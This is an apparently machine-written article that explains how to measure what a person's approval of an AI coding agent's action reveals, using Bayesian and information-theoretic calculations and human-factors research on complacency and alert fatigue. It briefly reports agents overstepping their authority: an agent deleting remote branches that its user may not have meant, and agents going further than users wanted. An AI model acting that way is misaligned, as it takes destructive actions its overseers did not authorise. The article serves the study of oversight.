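# Measuring whether a human reply to an AI agent carries real oversight information

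## What a reply to an agent can and cannot tell it

AI agents are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and carry out tasks with many steps and little help. Many of them stop at certain points and request a person's approval for their next action. This approval is one of the main forms of human oversight over such systems, and how much protection it gives depends on what the person's answer, often a single word, reveals about the action.

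Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a project's version history. A branch can exist on the programmer's own machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks out fourteen whose names match a pattern, and asks whether it may delete them. The programmer types "ok". This example adapts an incident in Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, in which an agent received the same vague request and issued a delete command for remote branches, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

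The "ok" gives the agent some kind of permission. It is much less clear whether the agent has also learned that the deletion is safe, or that the programmer wants these particular branches gone.

### Where people reply

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system with four parts: a model, a harness, an environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The model proposes the next step. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools, shows requests to the user and records the replies. The environment is whatever the actions change, in this case the team's code and its history. A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one specific action before it runs. Because the harness runs the commands the model proposes, it can block a command however the model interprets the reply, and it can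 keep a record of the same person's earlier replies.

In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation. Terminal sessions now start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the person. That makes prompts for single commands rarer, but people still reply to agents at other points. They approve or reject an agent's plans for changes before it makes any, answer its clarifying questions, and accept or complain about its finished work.

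How much a "yes" authorizes depends on where the user gives it. In Claude Code, one of the options for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so a user who chooses it gives up the chance to review each edit. The keyboard shortcut that normally cycles between permission modes also approves the plan if the user presses it while the plan prompt is open. A harness could therefore log an approval from someone who only meant to change the permission mode.

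Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), which presents a tool for reviewing agents' plans, cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which the agents frequently departed from the plans they had been told to follow. Reviewing the finished code can miss some of what an agent did, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the final files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The developers were describing their own habits and the sample was not representative, but the figure is a reason not to assume that someone who reviews code carefully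 also reviews commands carefully.

### Permission, evidence and responsibility

The programmer's "ok" may authorise the action, may be evidence that the action is safe and wanted, and may make the programmer responsible for the outcome. These tend to occur together in ordinary conversation, so it is easy to take one as proof of the others.

A reply can authorise an action without carrying any information about it. For example, Unix systems include a program called `yes`, which prints "y" repeatedly. A programmer who connects it to an agent's permission prompts has authorised whatever the agent proposes, and can hardly disown the results. But no "y" contains any information about the command it answers, because the program would print the same reply to a command that wiped the disk.

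People can come close to this. One of the ten software practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed said that, after so many confirmation requests, they had got into the habit of answering "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" and no longer talked the plan over with the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, though a high approval rate could also mean that most of the commands were fine.

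A reply can also give evidence without permission, as in "Looks right to me, but it's Dana's server, so ask her." Zhu and Cai allow for this by distinguishing the party that delegates authority from the operator who handles approvals on that party's behalf, who may be a different person. "Go ahead, I have no idea what this does" gives permission, but the speaker disclaims any knowledge of the action. An agent that classified both replies as "positive" would misread them both.

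It can also be hard to tell how much a user has authorised. Anthropic tested the model that reviews actions in auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the model let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent for the action. One user, for instance, had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, but had not mentioned force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic calls such material "approval-shaped evidence". Even if the model judged consent correctly, the action might still be unsafe. The programmer in the branch example could name all fourteen branches, unambiguously authorise their deletion, and still be wrong about what was in them.

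Terms of use can assign responsibility before anyone has read anything. Anthropic's security documentation tells Claude Code users that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". That duty gives the agent no reason to believe that a particular user has done the review.

### The action and the person's wishes

Oversight information is the amount by which a reply should change the estimated probability that an action is safe and wanted. That amount depends on how the person would have answered if the action had been bad. If a programmer would have typed "ok" to the deletion whatever the branches held, the estimate should not change. The same "ok" should raise the estimate if the programmer would probably have objected to a harmful deletion.

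Whether an action is "safe and wanted" depends on two kinds of fact. Some are about the action, such as whether one of the fourteen branches contains work that exists nowhere else, or whether a colleague still uses it. Others are about what the programmer wants, such as whether "old branches" meant the ones on the server, and whether "old" meant untouched for a month or for a year. A person can be a good source on only one of these.

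The practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. Judging the proposal was especially hard in unfamiliar code. One participant described a plan that depended on a network connection that another team's rules made impossible. The rule was deep in that team's wiki, and the plan did not mention it. Someone could have read the plan carefully, confirmed that it aimed at the right goal, and approved it without being able to notice the fault. Five of the ten practitioners had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work later or expected to inspect the result. Accepting a plan for those reasons can be a sensible use of time, but it isn't meant as a judgement that the plan is sound.

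A hurried "ok" can give the agent real information about what the programmer wants, but almost none about whether the action is safe. The programmer glances at the prompt, sees the words "delete" and "old branches", and recognises the task. If the agent had proposed rewriting the login page, the programmer would probably have said "no" even after only a glance. But the programmer has not opened the branches, and would have given the same answer if one of them had held a colleague's only copy of a month's work.

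Even as evidence of what a person wants, a reply is limited by how carefully they read the request. A person who skipped over the word "remote" has confirmed only that they want some branches deleted, which the agent already knew. What people want also depends partly on the facts they know. Most people who want old branches gone would change their minds if they learned about the colleague's work. The reply therefore reflects what the programmer wants given what they believe, and the agent may know more about the branches than they do.

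Sometimes the person has the facts the agent is missing. Another of Felder and colleagues' participants said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head", where no search of code or documents could find them. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an interface for working with agents that allows for such replies, and lists several ways that planning with a person might help: the person can resolve an ambiguous request, contribute prior knowledge of how to do the task, or plan better than the agent in some fields. These are hypotheses, and they all require the person to contribute something beyond a bare approval.

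### What a person needs before a reply can inform

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions under which a person who supervises an AI system can reduce its risks. The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. They also need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see what could go wrong and which intervention would help. The third condition is self-control, which includes being able to keep their attention on the task, and the fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

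The four conditions define effective oversight, which differs slightly from an informative reply. The difference is clearest for causal power. An onlooker who could not stop a command might still tell the agent something useful about it. But if the interface offers no working way to refuse, every reply will be a "yes", and a person who knows that refusal changes nothing has little reason to look. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give the example of a broken stop button. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes a similar distinction for software between an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action can still run, and an effective gate, which ties the rejection to a mechanism that blocks the action.

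How much the person replying can know depends heavily on what the prompt shows. If it shows only a delete command and a name pattern, even a careful programmer cannot tell from the prompt whether any work will be lost. To judge that, the programmer needs the list of branches, the date of the last change to each, and some sign of whether the changes have reached the main version of the code.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the definition. They take it to mean roughly knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover, and they add that an incompetent overseer is unlikely to meet those conditions. Competence still deserves separate attention from an agent weighing a reply, because a better prompt can supply missing facts at once but cannot quickly teach someone to read a shell command. Time also affects whether the conditions are met. A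 person with a few seconds to respond may not absorb the evidence, and in extreme cases the chance to intervene passes before they can press the button.

Few users want their own projects damaged, but their intentions may still conflict with careful oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe the role conflict of an overseer who also relies on the system to get a job done. For example, a manager may have to keep a hiring tool fair while also using it to find the best candidates. A programmer answering permission prompts is in much the same position, because each careful check delays the work the programmer is waiting for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that more motivating and satisfying oversight work could make fitting intentions more likely, but concedes that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from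 overseeing badly.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. This is hard to reconcile with documentation that makes the approver responsible in every case. A user who could not see what the branches contained may be responsible under the documentation without being morally responsible.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan found the same pattern in government. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green argues that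 nearly all the research contradicts this. People often have the power to override algorithms already, and they tend to use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more, even when the output is wrong. The policies also shift blame towards whoever is closest to the decision. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had put the system's error rate at 96%.

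Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has clearly defined what makes it effective. The two positions are closer than they seem. Green shows that the right to override a system does not bring the knowledge needed to use that right well, which is a failure of epistemic access, one of the four conditions. These conditions are a conceptual proposal, and Sterz and colleagues say it will take considerable empirical research to trace how particular working arrangements affect them.

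Green's evidence also comes mostly from people judging predictions, such as whether two faces match or whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is directly relevant to whether a programmer can tell that a deletion is safe, but much less relevant to whether the programmer meant the local branches or the remote ones, which no algorithm is better placed to know. Even on that question, the way a system presents a case can change what people pay attention to. In simulated court decisions that Green cites, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Similarly, a prompt that describes fourteen branches as "stale" may draw the programmer's attention to their age and away from who owns them.

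## Calculating what an approval is worth as evidence

An agent that reads an "ok" has much the same problem as a doctor who reads a negative test result. The test misses some cases of the disease and raises some false alarms, so the doctor has to work out how much the result should change the estimated probability of disease. The same arithmetic works for replies. The disease corresponds to a bad proposal, meaning one that is unsafe or unwanted, and the test corresponds to the reviewer, the person whose reply the agent is weighing. A rejection corresponds to a positive result and an approval to a negative one.

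### From three rates to a risk

The calculation needs three rates. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are bad. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that the reviewer rejects or questions, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects. For medical tests, these last two are called sensitivity and the false positive rate (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022, *Fifty years of Shannon information theory*).

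This example uses a base rate of 1%, a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-rejection rate of 3%. The 1% is an assumption. The other two figures come from Anthropic, but they cover different people in different settings, so the example illustrates the method and does not describe any actual group of reviewers. In the company's study, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The 3% is the share of permission prompts that ordinary Claude Code users reject. That share includes any bad commands they rejected, so it only approximates the false-rejection rate. Excluding bad commands would lower it to about 2.9% under these assumptions, which hardly affects the results.

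Of 100,000 proposals like the branch deletion, 1,000 would be bad, and the reviewer would reject 136 of those and approve 864. Of the 99,000 good ones, the reviewer would reject 2,970 and approve 96,030. So 864 of the 96,894 approved proposals would be bad, which means an approval lowers the risk from 1% to 0.89%. Of the 3,106 rejected proposals, 136 would be bad, so a rejection raises the risk to 4.4%.

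The likelihood ratio gives the same answer in fewer steps. It is the probability of a reply if the action is bad, divided by its probability if the action is good. For an approval, that is 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.89. Multiplying the odds that the action is bad by this ratio gives the new odds, so 1 to 99 becomes 0.89 to 99, a probability of 0.89%. The ratio and the percentage are nearly equal only because the base rate is 1%. A ratio of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, and the closer an approval's ratio is to zero, the more the approval lowers the risk.

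A reviewer who caught 90% of bad proposals, with the same 3% of false rejections, would give much more useful replies:

| | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Risk after an approval | 0.89% | 0.10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 4.5 | 30 |
| Risk after a rejection | 4.4% | 23% |
| Share of all proposals approved | 96.9% | 96.1% |

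Even after the better reviewer rejects it, the action is still more likely to be good than bad. The agent has to stop anyway, because it no longer has permission.

The uncertainty about the 3% false-rejection rate has little effect on the value of an approval. If the true rate were zero, an approval from the weaker reviewer would have a likelihood ratio of 0.86 instead of 0.89. The ratio for a rejection is far more sensitive, and would be 13.6 instead of 4.5 if the false-rejection rate were 1%. To judge what an approval is worth, an agent therefore mainly needs a good estimate of the catch rate.

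That catch rate has to apply to the bad proposals that reach the reviewer. If the harness already blocks obviously destructive commands, the base rate of bad proposals falls, but those that remain are harder to spot, so a catch rate measured on obvious dangers will be too high for them. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, where they define a signal's marginal value as how much it improves decisions beyond the information the decision-maker already has. Their model concerns a person who receives advice from an AI, but it also applies when an AI receives approval from a person. If the programmer judges the branch deletion entirely from the agent's summary, the "ok" may add very little to what the agent knew.

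Counting bad actions also requires a definition of "bad". Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three language-model personas label the same 125 agent actions, chosen to be difficult. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The personas were stand-ins for human reviewers, but people with different tolerances for risk would presumably also disagree about the base rate, and therefore about which bad actions each reviewer had caught.

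The agent can run the calculation separately for whether the action is wanted and whether it is safe. Suppose the programmer would notice 90% of proposals unrelated to the task, but only 13.6% of those that would destroy someone's work. If 1% of proposals have each fault, the same "ok" cuts the risk of an irrelevant action by about 90% and leaves the risk of lost work almost unchanged.

### Suspicion and skill

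A reviewer can achieve a high catch rate by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) proposes ways to test how well people check AI-assisted work. It warns that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and it recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting how often people wrongly change them.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, treats a reviewer's ability to tell bad proposals from good ones and their readiness to reject as two separate quantities. The ability, written d′, is the gap between the catch rate and the false-rejection rate after converting both to positions on a normal curve. It is about 0.8 for the weaker reviewer and about 3.2 for the stronger one. The readiness to reject depends on where the reviewer draws the line between acceptable and suspicious.

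If the weaker reviewer moved that line far enough to catch 90% of bad proposals, without getting better at telling good from bad, they would also reject about 69% of good ones. Their approvals would be worth more as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.32, but most of the agent's useful work would stop. Advice to "be more careful" could have this effect if it only made the reviewer more willing to say no. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study whose overseers are language models, proposes that the extra detail in longer records of an agent's work can also make an overseer more willing to reject, which raises false alarms on correct work without necessarily changing how well the overseer recognises errors.

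### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

If 99% of an agent's proposals are good, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. The two reviewers in the table approve 96.9% and 96.1%. Someone who rejected a random 3% of prompts without looking would approve 97%. The approval rate barely distinguishes these people because bad proposals are so rare that the rate depends almost entirely on how often each person approves good ones.

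Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, yet infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve commands reflexively. That may well be true, but the study with planted commands is much better evidence, because the researchers knew the command was bad. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests they are willing to push back at other points but does not show how carefully they read commands. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting it may be the easiest way to ask for a revision.

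Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how often people disagree with an agent, since a decline may reflect growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. The rate alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are bad, and a reviewer who catches 90% of the bad ones approves 92.7% of all proposals. If the agent improves until only 1% are bad, approvals rise to 96.1%. If the agent stays the same but the reviewer starts catching only 13.6% of bad proposals, approvals rise to 96.5%. About 0.1% of approved actions are bad in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second.

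An approval rate is more useful once someone has independently measured how many proposals are bad. If 10% of proposals are known to be bad and the reviewer rejects only 3% of all proposals, the reviewer cannot be catching more than 30% of the bad ones, even if every rejection is correct. Zhu and Cai recommend that evaluations of oversight measure detection and the quality of interventions, not just check that an approval step exists.

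### Replies that carry no information

The program that answers "y" to every prompt has a catch rate and a false-rejection rate of zero. It approves good and bad actions alike, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the risk stays at 1%. The same holds for the person who rejects 3% of prompts at random. They catch 3% of bad proposals but reject good ones just as often, so neither their approvals nor their rejections should change the estimate.

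*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is a theoretical model of a robot deciding whether to ask a human before acting. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human allows or stops it. It does not know how much the action is worth to the human. If the human allows the action exactly when it benefits them, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful.

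The advantage disappears if the human's choice has nothing to do with the action. If the human allows 97% of plans at random and the robot waits for a decision, an action with an expected worth of 10 is worth 9.7, and one with an expected worth of −10 is worth −9.7, whereas switching off would be worth 0. Real people fall between these extremes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a parameter for how noisy the human's choices are. Their example of a very noisy human is a toddler alone in a self-driving car with a large red off switch.

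An approval can even be evidence that a command is bad. Turan's test set includes a harmless command that looks alarming because it deletes a folder of downloaded packages, and destructive commands disguised by encoding. A reviewer who judged such commands by appearance could reject good ones more often than bad ones. An approval from that reviewer would then have a likelihood ratio above 1 and should slightly raise the agent's estimate that the command is bad.

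### Measuring information in bits

The likelihood ratio describes one reply. Mutual information measures how informative replies are on average, which helps when comparing reviewers or two designs for a prompt. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, defines it as the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the disease, averaged over all possible results.

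Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. An action with a 1% chance of being bad has only 0.081 bits, because "good" is already a safe guess. Even a careful reviewer can't supply more information than that on average.

The calculation adds one term for each of the four combinations of action and reply. Each term is the combination's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability divided by what it would be if action and reply were independent. If they are independent, all four terms are zero. For the weaker reviewer, a bad and rejected action contributes 0.0029 bits, a bad and approved one −0.0014, a good and approved one 0.0015, and a good and rejected one −0.0015. The terms sum to about 0.0015 bits, or 2% of the possible 0.081. The reviewer with the 90% catch rate provides about 0.039 bits, or 48%.

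Almost all of the weaker reviewer's information comes from the rare rejections. A single approval provides about 0.00009 bits and a single rejection about 0.045 bits, using Benish's measure of the information in one specific result.

Mutual information changes with the base rate even if the reviewer's behavior stays the same. At a base rate of 10%, the weaker reviewer would provide about 0.013 bits, more than eight times as much, but the likelihood ratio of an approval would still be 0.89. Comparing two reviewers in bits is therefore fair only if they see similar proposals.

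The value of an approval as evidence also depends on how much of the reply the harness keeps. Benish describes an analysis of exercise heart tests in which reducing six grades of result to "positive" or "negative" lost about a third of the information over most of the range of base rates. A harness that records only "approved" or "rejected" may similarly discard information in the person's wording.

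### Measuring information by the loss it avoids

Bits don't measure what is at stake. In *Efficient Choice of Information Services* (1968), the economist Jacob Marschak imagines a perfectly reliable forecaster who offers to tell him, for $1,000, either whether it will rain on a day a year from now or whether the stock holding his entire fortune will become worthless. Each event has a 50% chance, so each answer contains one bit, but Marschak would obviously not value them equally.

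The value of information takes the stakes into account. Amin and colleagues define it as how much a signal lowers the minimum expected loss a decision-maker can achieve. It is never negative, because a decision-maker who uses signals well can ignore a useless one.

Suppose that deleting the wrong branches would mean 50 hours of rebuilding, and that leaving old branches in place would cause one hour of inconvenience. With no reply, the agent does better to delete, with an expected loss of 1% of 50 hours, or 30 minutes. Following the weaker reviewer's replies reduces the expected loss to 27.7 minutes, so each reply is worth about 2.3 minutes. The better reviewer's replies are worth about 25 minutes each. If answering the prompt takes the programmer three minutes of reading and lost concentration, only the better reviewer's reply saves more time than it takes.

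If the lost work would take 500 hours to rebuild and the risk before any reply is 1%, leaving the branches alone is the better choice. The weaker reviewer's approval lowers the risk to 0.89%, and leaving them alone is still better, so the reply has no value as evidence. In general, the weaker reviewer's reply can change the best decision only if the harm is between about 22 and 111 times the loss from wrongly stopping. For the reviewer with the 90% catch rate, the range is about 3 to 960 times.

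Researchers already use this measure to decide when an agent should ask a question. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. In their tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) estimates the gain by simulation. The assistant samples something the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a question, updates its beliefs and works out how well it could then act. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how realistic the simulated user is. If the simulated user reads every question, the estimate will be too high for people who don't.

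*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer has no positive information value if it does not change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation, or the value of its later actions. A careless "yes" can therefore still be worth requesting when the agent needs permission, even though it does not change the estimated risk.

Once a reply has arrived, the likelihood ratio is the right tool for updating the risk. The value of information is suited to deciding whether to ask at all, but it requires a rough estimate of how bad each possible mistake would be, and often nobody can give one. Casagrande and colleagues trace the use of information measures in medicine to a 1971 paper by Good and Card, who proposed them as substitutes where the real costs and benefits were hard to estimate. Mutual information can be used in the same way to compare reviewers.

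### Why ten approvals are not ten checks

A reviewer can miss a bad proposal by not examining it, or by examining it and failing to see the problem. A two-state model separates these cases. The reviewer examines a proposal with probability *a*. If they examine a bad proposal, they catch it with probability *c*. If they do not examine a proposal, they approve it. The catch rate for bad proposals is then *a* × *c*.

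A catch rate of 13.6% could come from a reviewer who examines 17% of proposals and catches 80% of the bad ones among them, or from one who examines 68% and catches 20%. A single approval from either reviewer is worth the same as evidence, but repeated approvals differ in value between the two. The first reviewer mostly needs a reason to examine more proposals, and the second needs better information or more expertise.

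Suppose the agent splits the branch deletion into ten prompts, each containing the same visible sign that a colleague's work is at risk. If every reply were an independent check with a 13.6% catch rate, the deletion would get through only 23% of the time (0.864^10). But suppose the first reviewer's attention lasts the whole session, so that they examine either all ten prompts or none. There is an 83% chance that they examine none, and in that case the extra prompts don't help, so the deletion gets through 83% of the time.

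Treating the ten approvals as independent would lower the estimated risk from 1% to about 0.32%. In the two-state model, they lower it only to 0.97%, which is higher than the 0.89% after a single approval. The model assumes that only a person who is examining the prompts rejects good proposals. To produce an overall false-rejection rate of 3%, that person must reject about 18% of good proposals, so ten approvals in a row make it likely that nobody was examining the prompts. If the person instead makes one judgement and repeats it, the nine later replies add no evidence and the risk stays at 0.89%.

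The same issue arises when a person approves ten different commands in a row. With these figures, the probability that the person is examining the prompts falls from 17% to under 3%. But if people who examine prompts never reject good ones, it falls only to about 16%, because a careful reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. How far an unbroken run lowers the probability therefore depends on how often attentive people reject good proposals, which can't be determined from the run itself.

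Independent checks provide much stronger evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, with a doctor and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. One positive finding raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent ones raise it to 83.1%. They use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping evidence as independent. An agent that multiplies the likelihood ratios of ten hurried approvals makes this mistake.

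Medical tests often provide partly overlapping information. Benish analyses two tests for blood clots in the deep veins that provide 0.111 and 0.125 bits separately but only 0.197 bits together, because the first test already provides some of the information in the second.

How long a person's attention stays in one state has to be measured, and the all-or-nothing session is an extreme case. Experiments on perception and choice provide some evidence for lasting states. *Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals* fits a two-state model to the decisions of mice and finds that they respond strongly to what they see in one state and weakly in the other. In *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys*, monkeys accepted or rejected offers in long runs, and a two-state model fitted best. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates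 between external and internal modes* reports that people also shift between modes, with more lapses in one than in the other. These tasks are very different from reading shell commands, so they support the form of the model but not any particular values for *a* and *c*.

Nuclear safety engineers have a rougher method for the cases in between. Their standard equations raise the probability of failing a task if the person has just failed the previous one. The increase closes none of the gap to certainty for independent tasks, 5%, 14.3% or 50% of it for partly dependent tasks, and all of it for completely dependent ones. In the two-state example, someone who missed the problem at the first prompt has a 97% chance of missing it at the second, compared with 86% if the checks were independent, which is a dependence of about 77% on this scale.

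Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the original handbook gave no documented basis for the engineers' fixed levels and recommended revising them, and that the field has still used them unchanged for more than four decades. Their own estimates, from student operators in a simulated nuclear plant, ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which the same person failed both tasks, so the numbers are very uncertain, but they don't support a single default.

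Boring, a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory, argues that successive errors usually go together because the same conditions, such as stress or lack of time, affect both, not because one error causes the next. For a programmer answering prompts, the conditions might be a deadline or unfamiliar code. Rewording the question or asking it again a minute later would not change those conditions.

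## Why people stop checking automated systems

The value of an approval depends mainly on the reviewer's catch rate, which can change within an hour. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, began measuring such changes in flight simulators because pilots were spending more time watching automated systems.

The research describes two habits. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A complacent programmer approves an agent's request to delete branches without opening the list of branches. Automation bias means following the system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A programmer with this bias may read the whole prompt, but accepts the agent's label "stale" as proof that nobody needs the branches.

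Both habits lead to errors of omission and commission, and the agent receives the same "ok" in either case. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it, as when the agent's summary leaves out a colleague's unmerged work and the programmer never finds it. In a commission error, the person follows the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. For example, the list might show that someone changed one of the branches yesterday, but the programmer deletes it anyway because the agent recommended it.

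### The cockpit experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants handled tracking and fuel management while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions and sometimes missed one. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant-reliability group were much worse at detecting the routine's failures than those in the variable-reliability group.

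The constant condition included a routine that was steadily poor, so people may relax because a system is predictable as well as because it is good. The effect also depended on people having other work to do, as a programmer does after starting an agent and turning to something else. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

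*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured omission and commission errors separately, which Skitka published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

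The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Only one student never followed a wrong recommendation, and 23% followed all six. If each wrong recommendation counts as a bad proposal, students caught only about 35% of them, even though the contrary evidence was on the same screen.

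The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain the extra errors. The aid still improved their overall performance, from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7, because its help on ordinary events outweighed those errors.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not remove it, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. However, in a study of people working alone and in two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following an aid's wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing events the aid did not flag). This may be because a warning about bad advice gives people something specific to check,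 while nothing prompts them to look for an event the aid never mentions. Working in pairs reduced neither kind of error.

Experience makes people less likely to follow wrong automated suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

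### Rare faults and repeated warnings

The calculations for approvals kept the catch rate fixed while the base rate changed, but research on visual search suggests that the two fall together. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If false alarms are few, about 0.3% of the trials that people call clear at 1% prevalence still contain a target. Using the 7% miss rate for common targets would give an estimate of about 0.07%.

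*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show this effect too. It is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes Wolfe's attempts, which included slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

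Older research on vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. In medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A prompt to approve a shell command generally waits for an answer too, so unlimited time may not be enough for people to find a rare fault.

Part of the explanation may be a change in how readily people say that something is wrong. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one of the studies, individuals missed more than half the targets at 10% prevalence. Combining several people's judgements by majority vote raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies an error that most voters make.

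Lapses of attention are another possible cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. In the two-state model of a reviewer, these misses correspond to proposals that the person never really examined.

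Habituation is a separate mechanism, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied alert fatigue among 112 primary care clinicians in 2017, using several years of electronic health records. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in a patient visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. Dismissing a medical alert is the easy response, as is approving an agent's prompt, and both let the action go ahead.

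The same study did not find the steady decline in responses to newly introduced reminders that would be expected if people simply became desensitised over time. The total number of prompts a person has answered may therefore matter less than how many arrive together and how many repeat something the person has already seen. The study was observational, and visits that trigger many reminders are also likely to be complicated, so the reminders may not account for the whole drop.

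### Trials with language models and medical AI

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some problems correctly and, on others, to give the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

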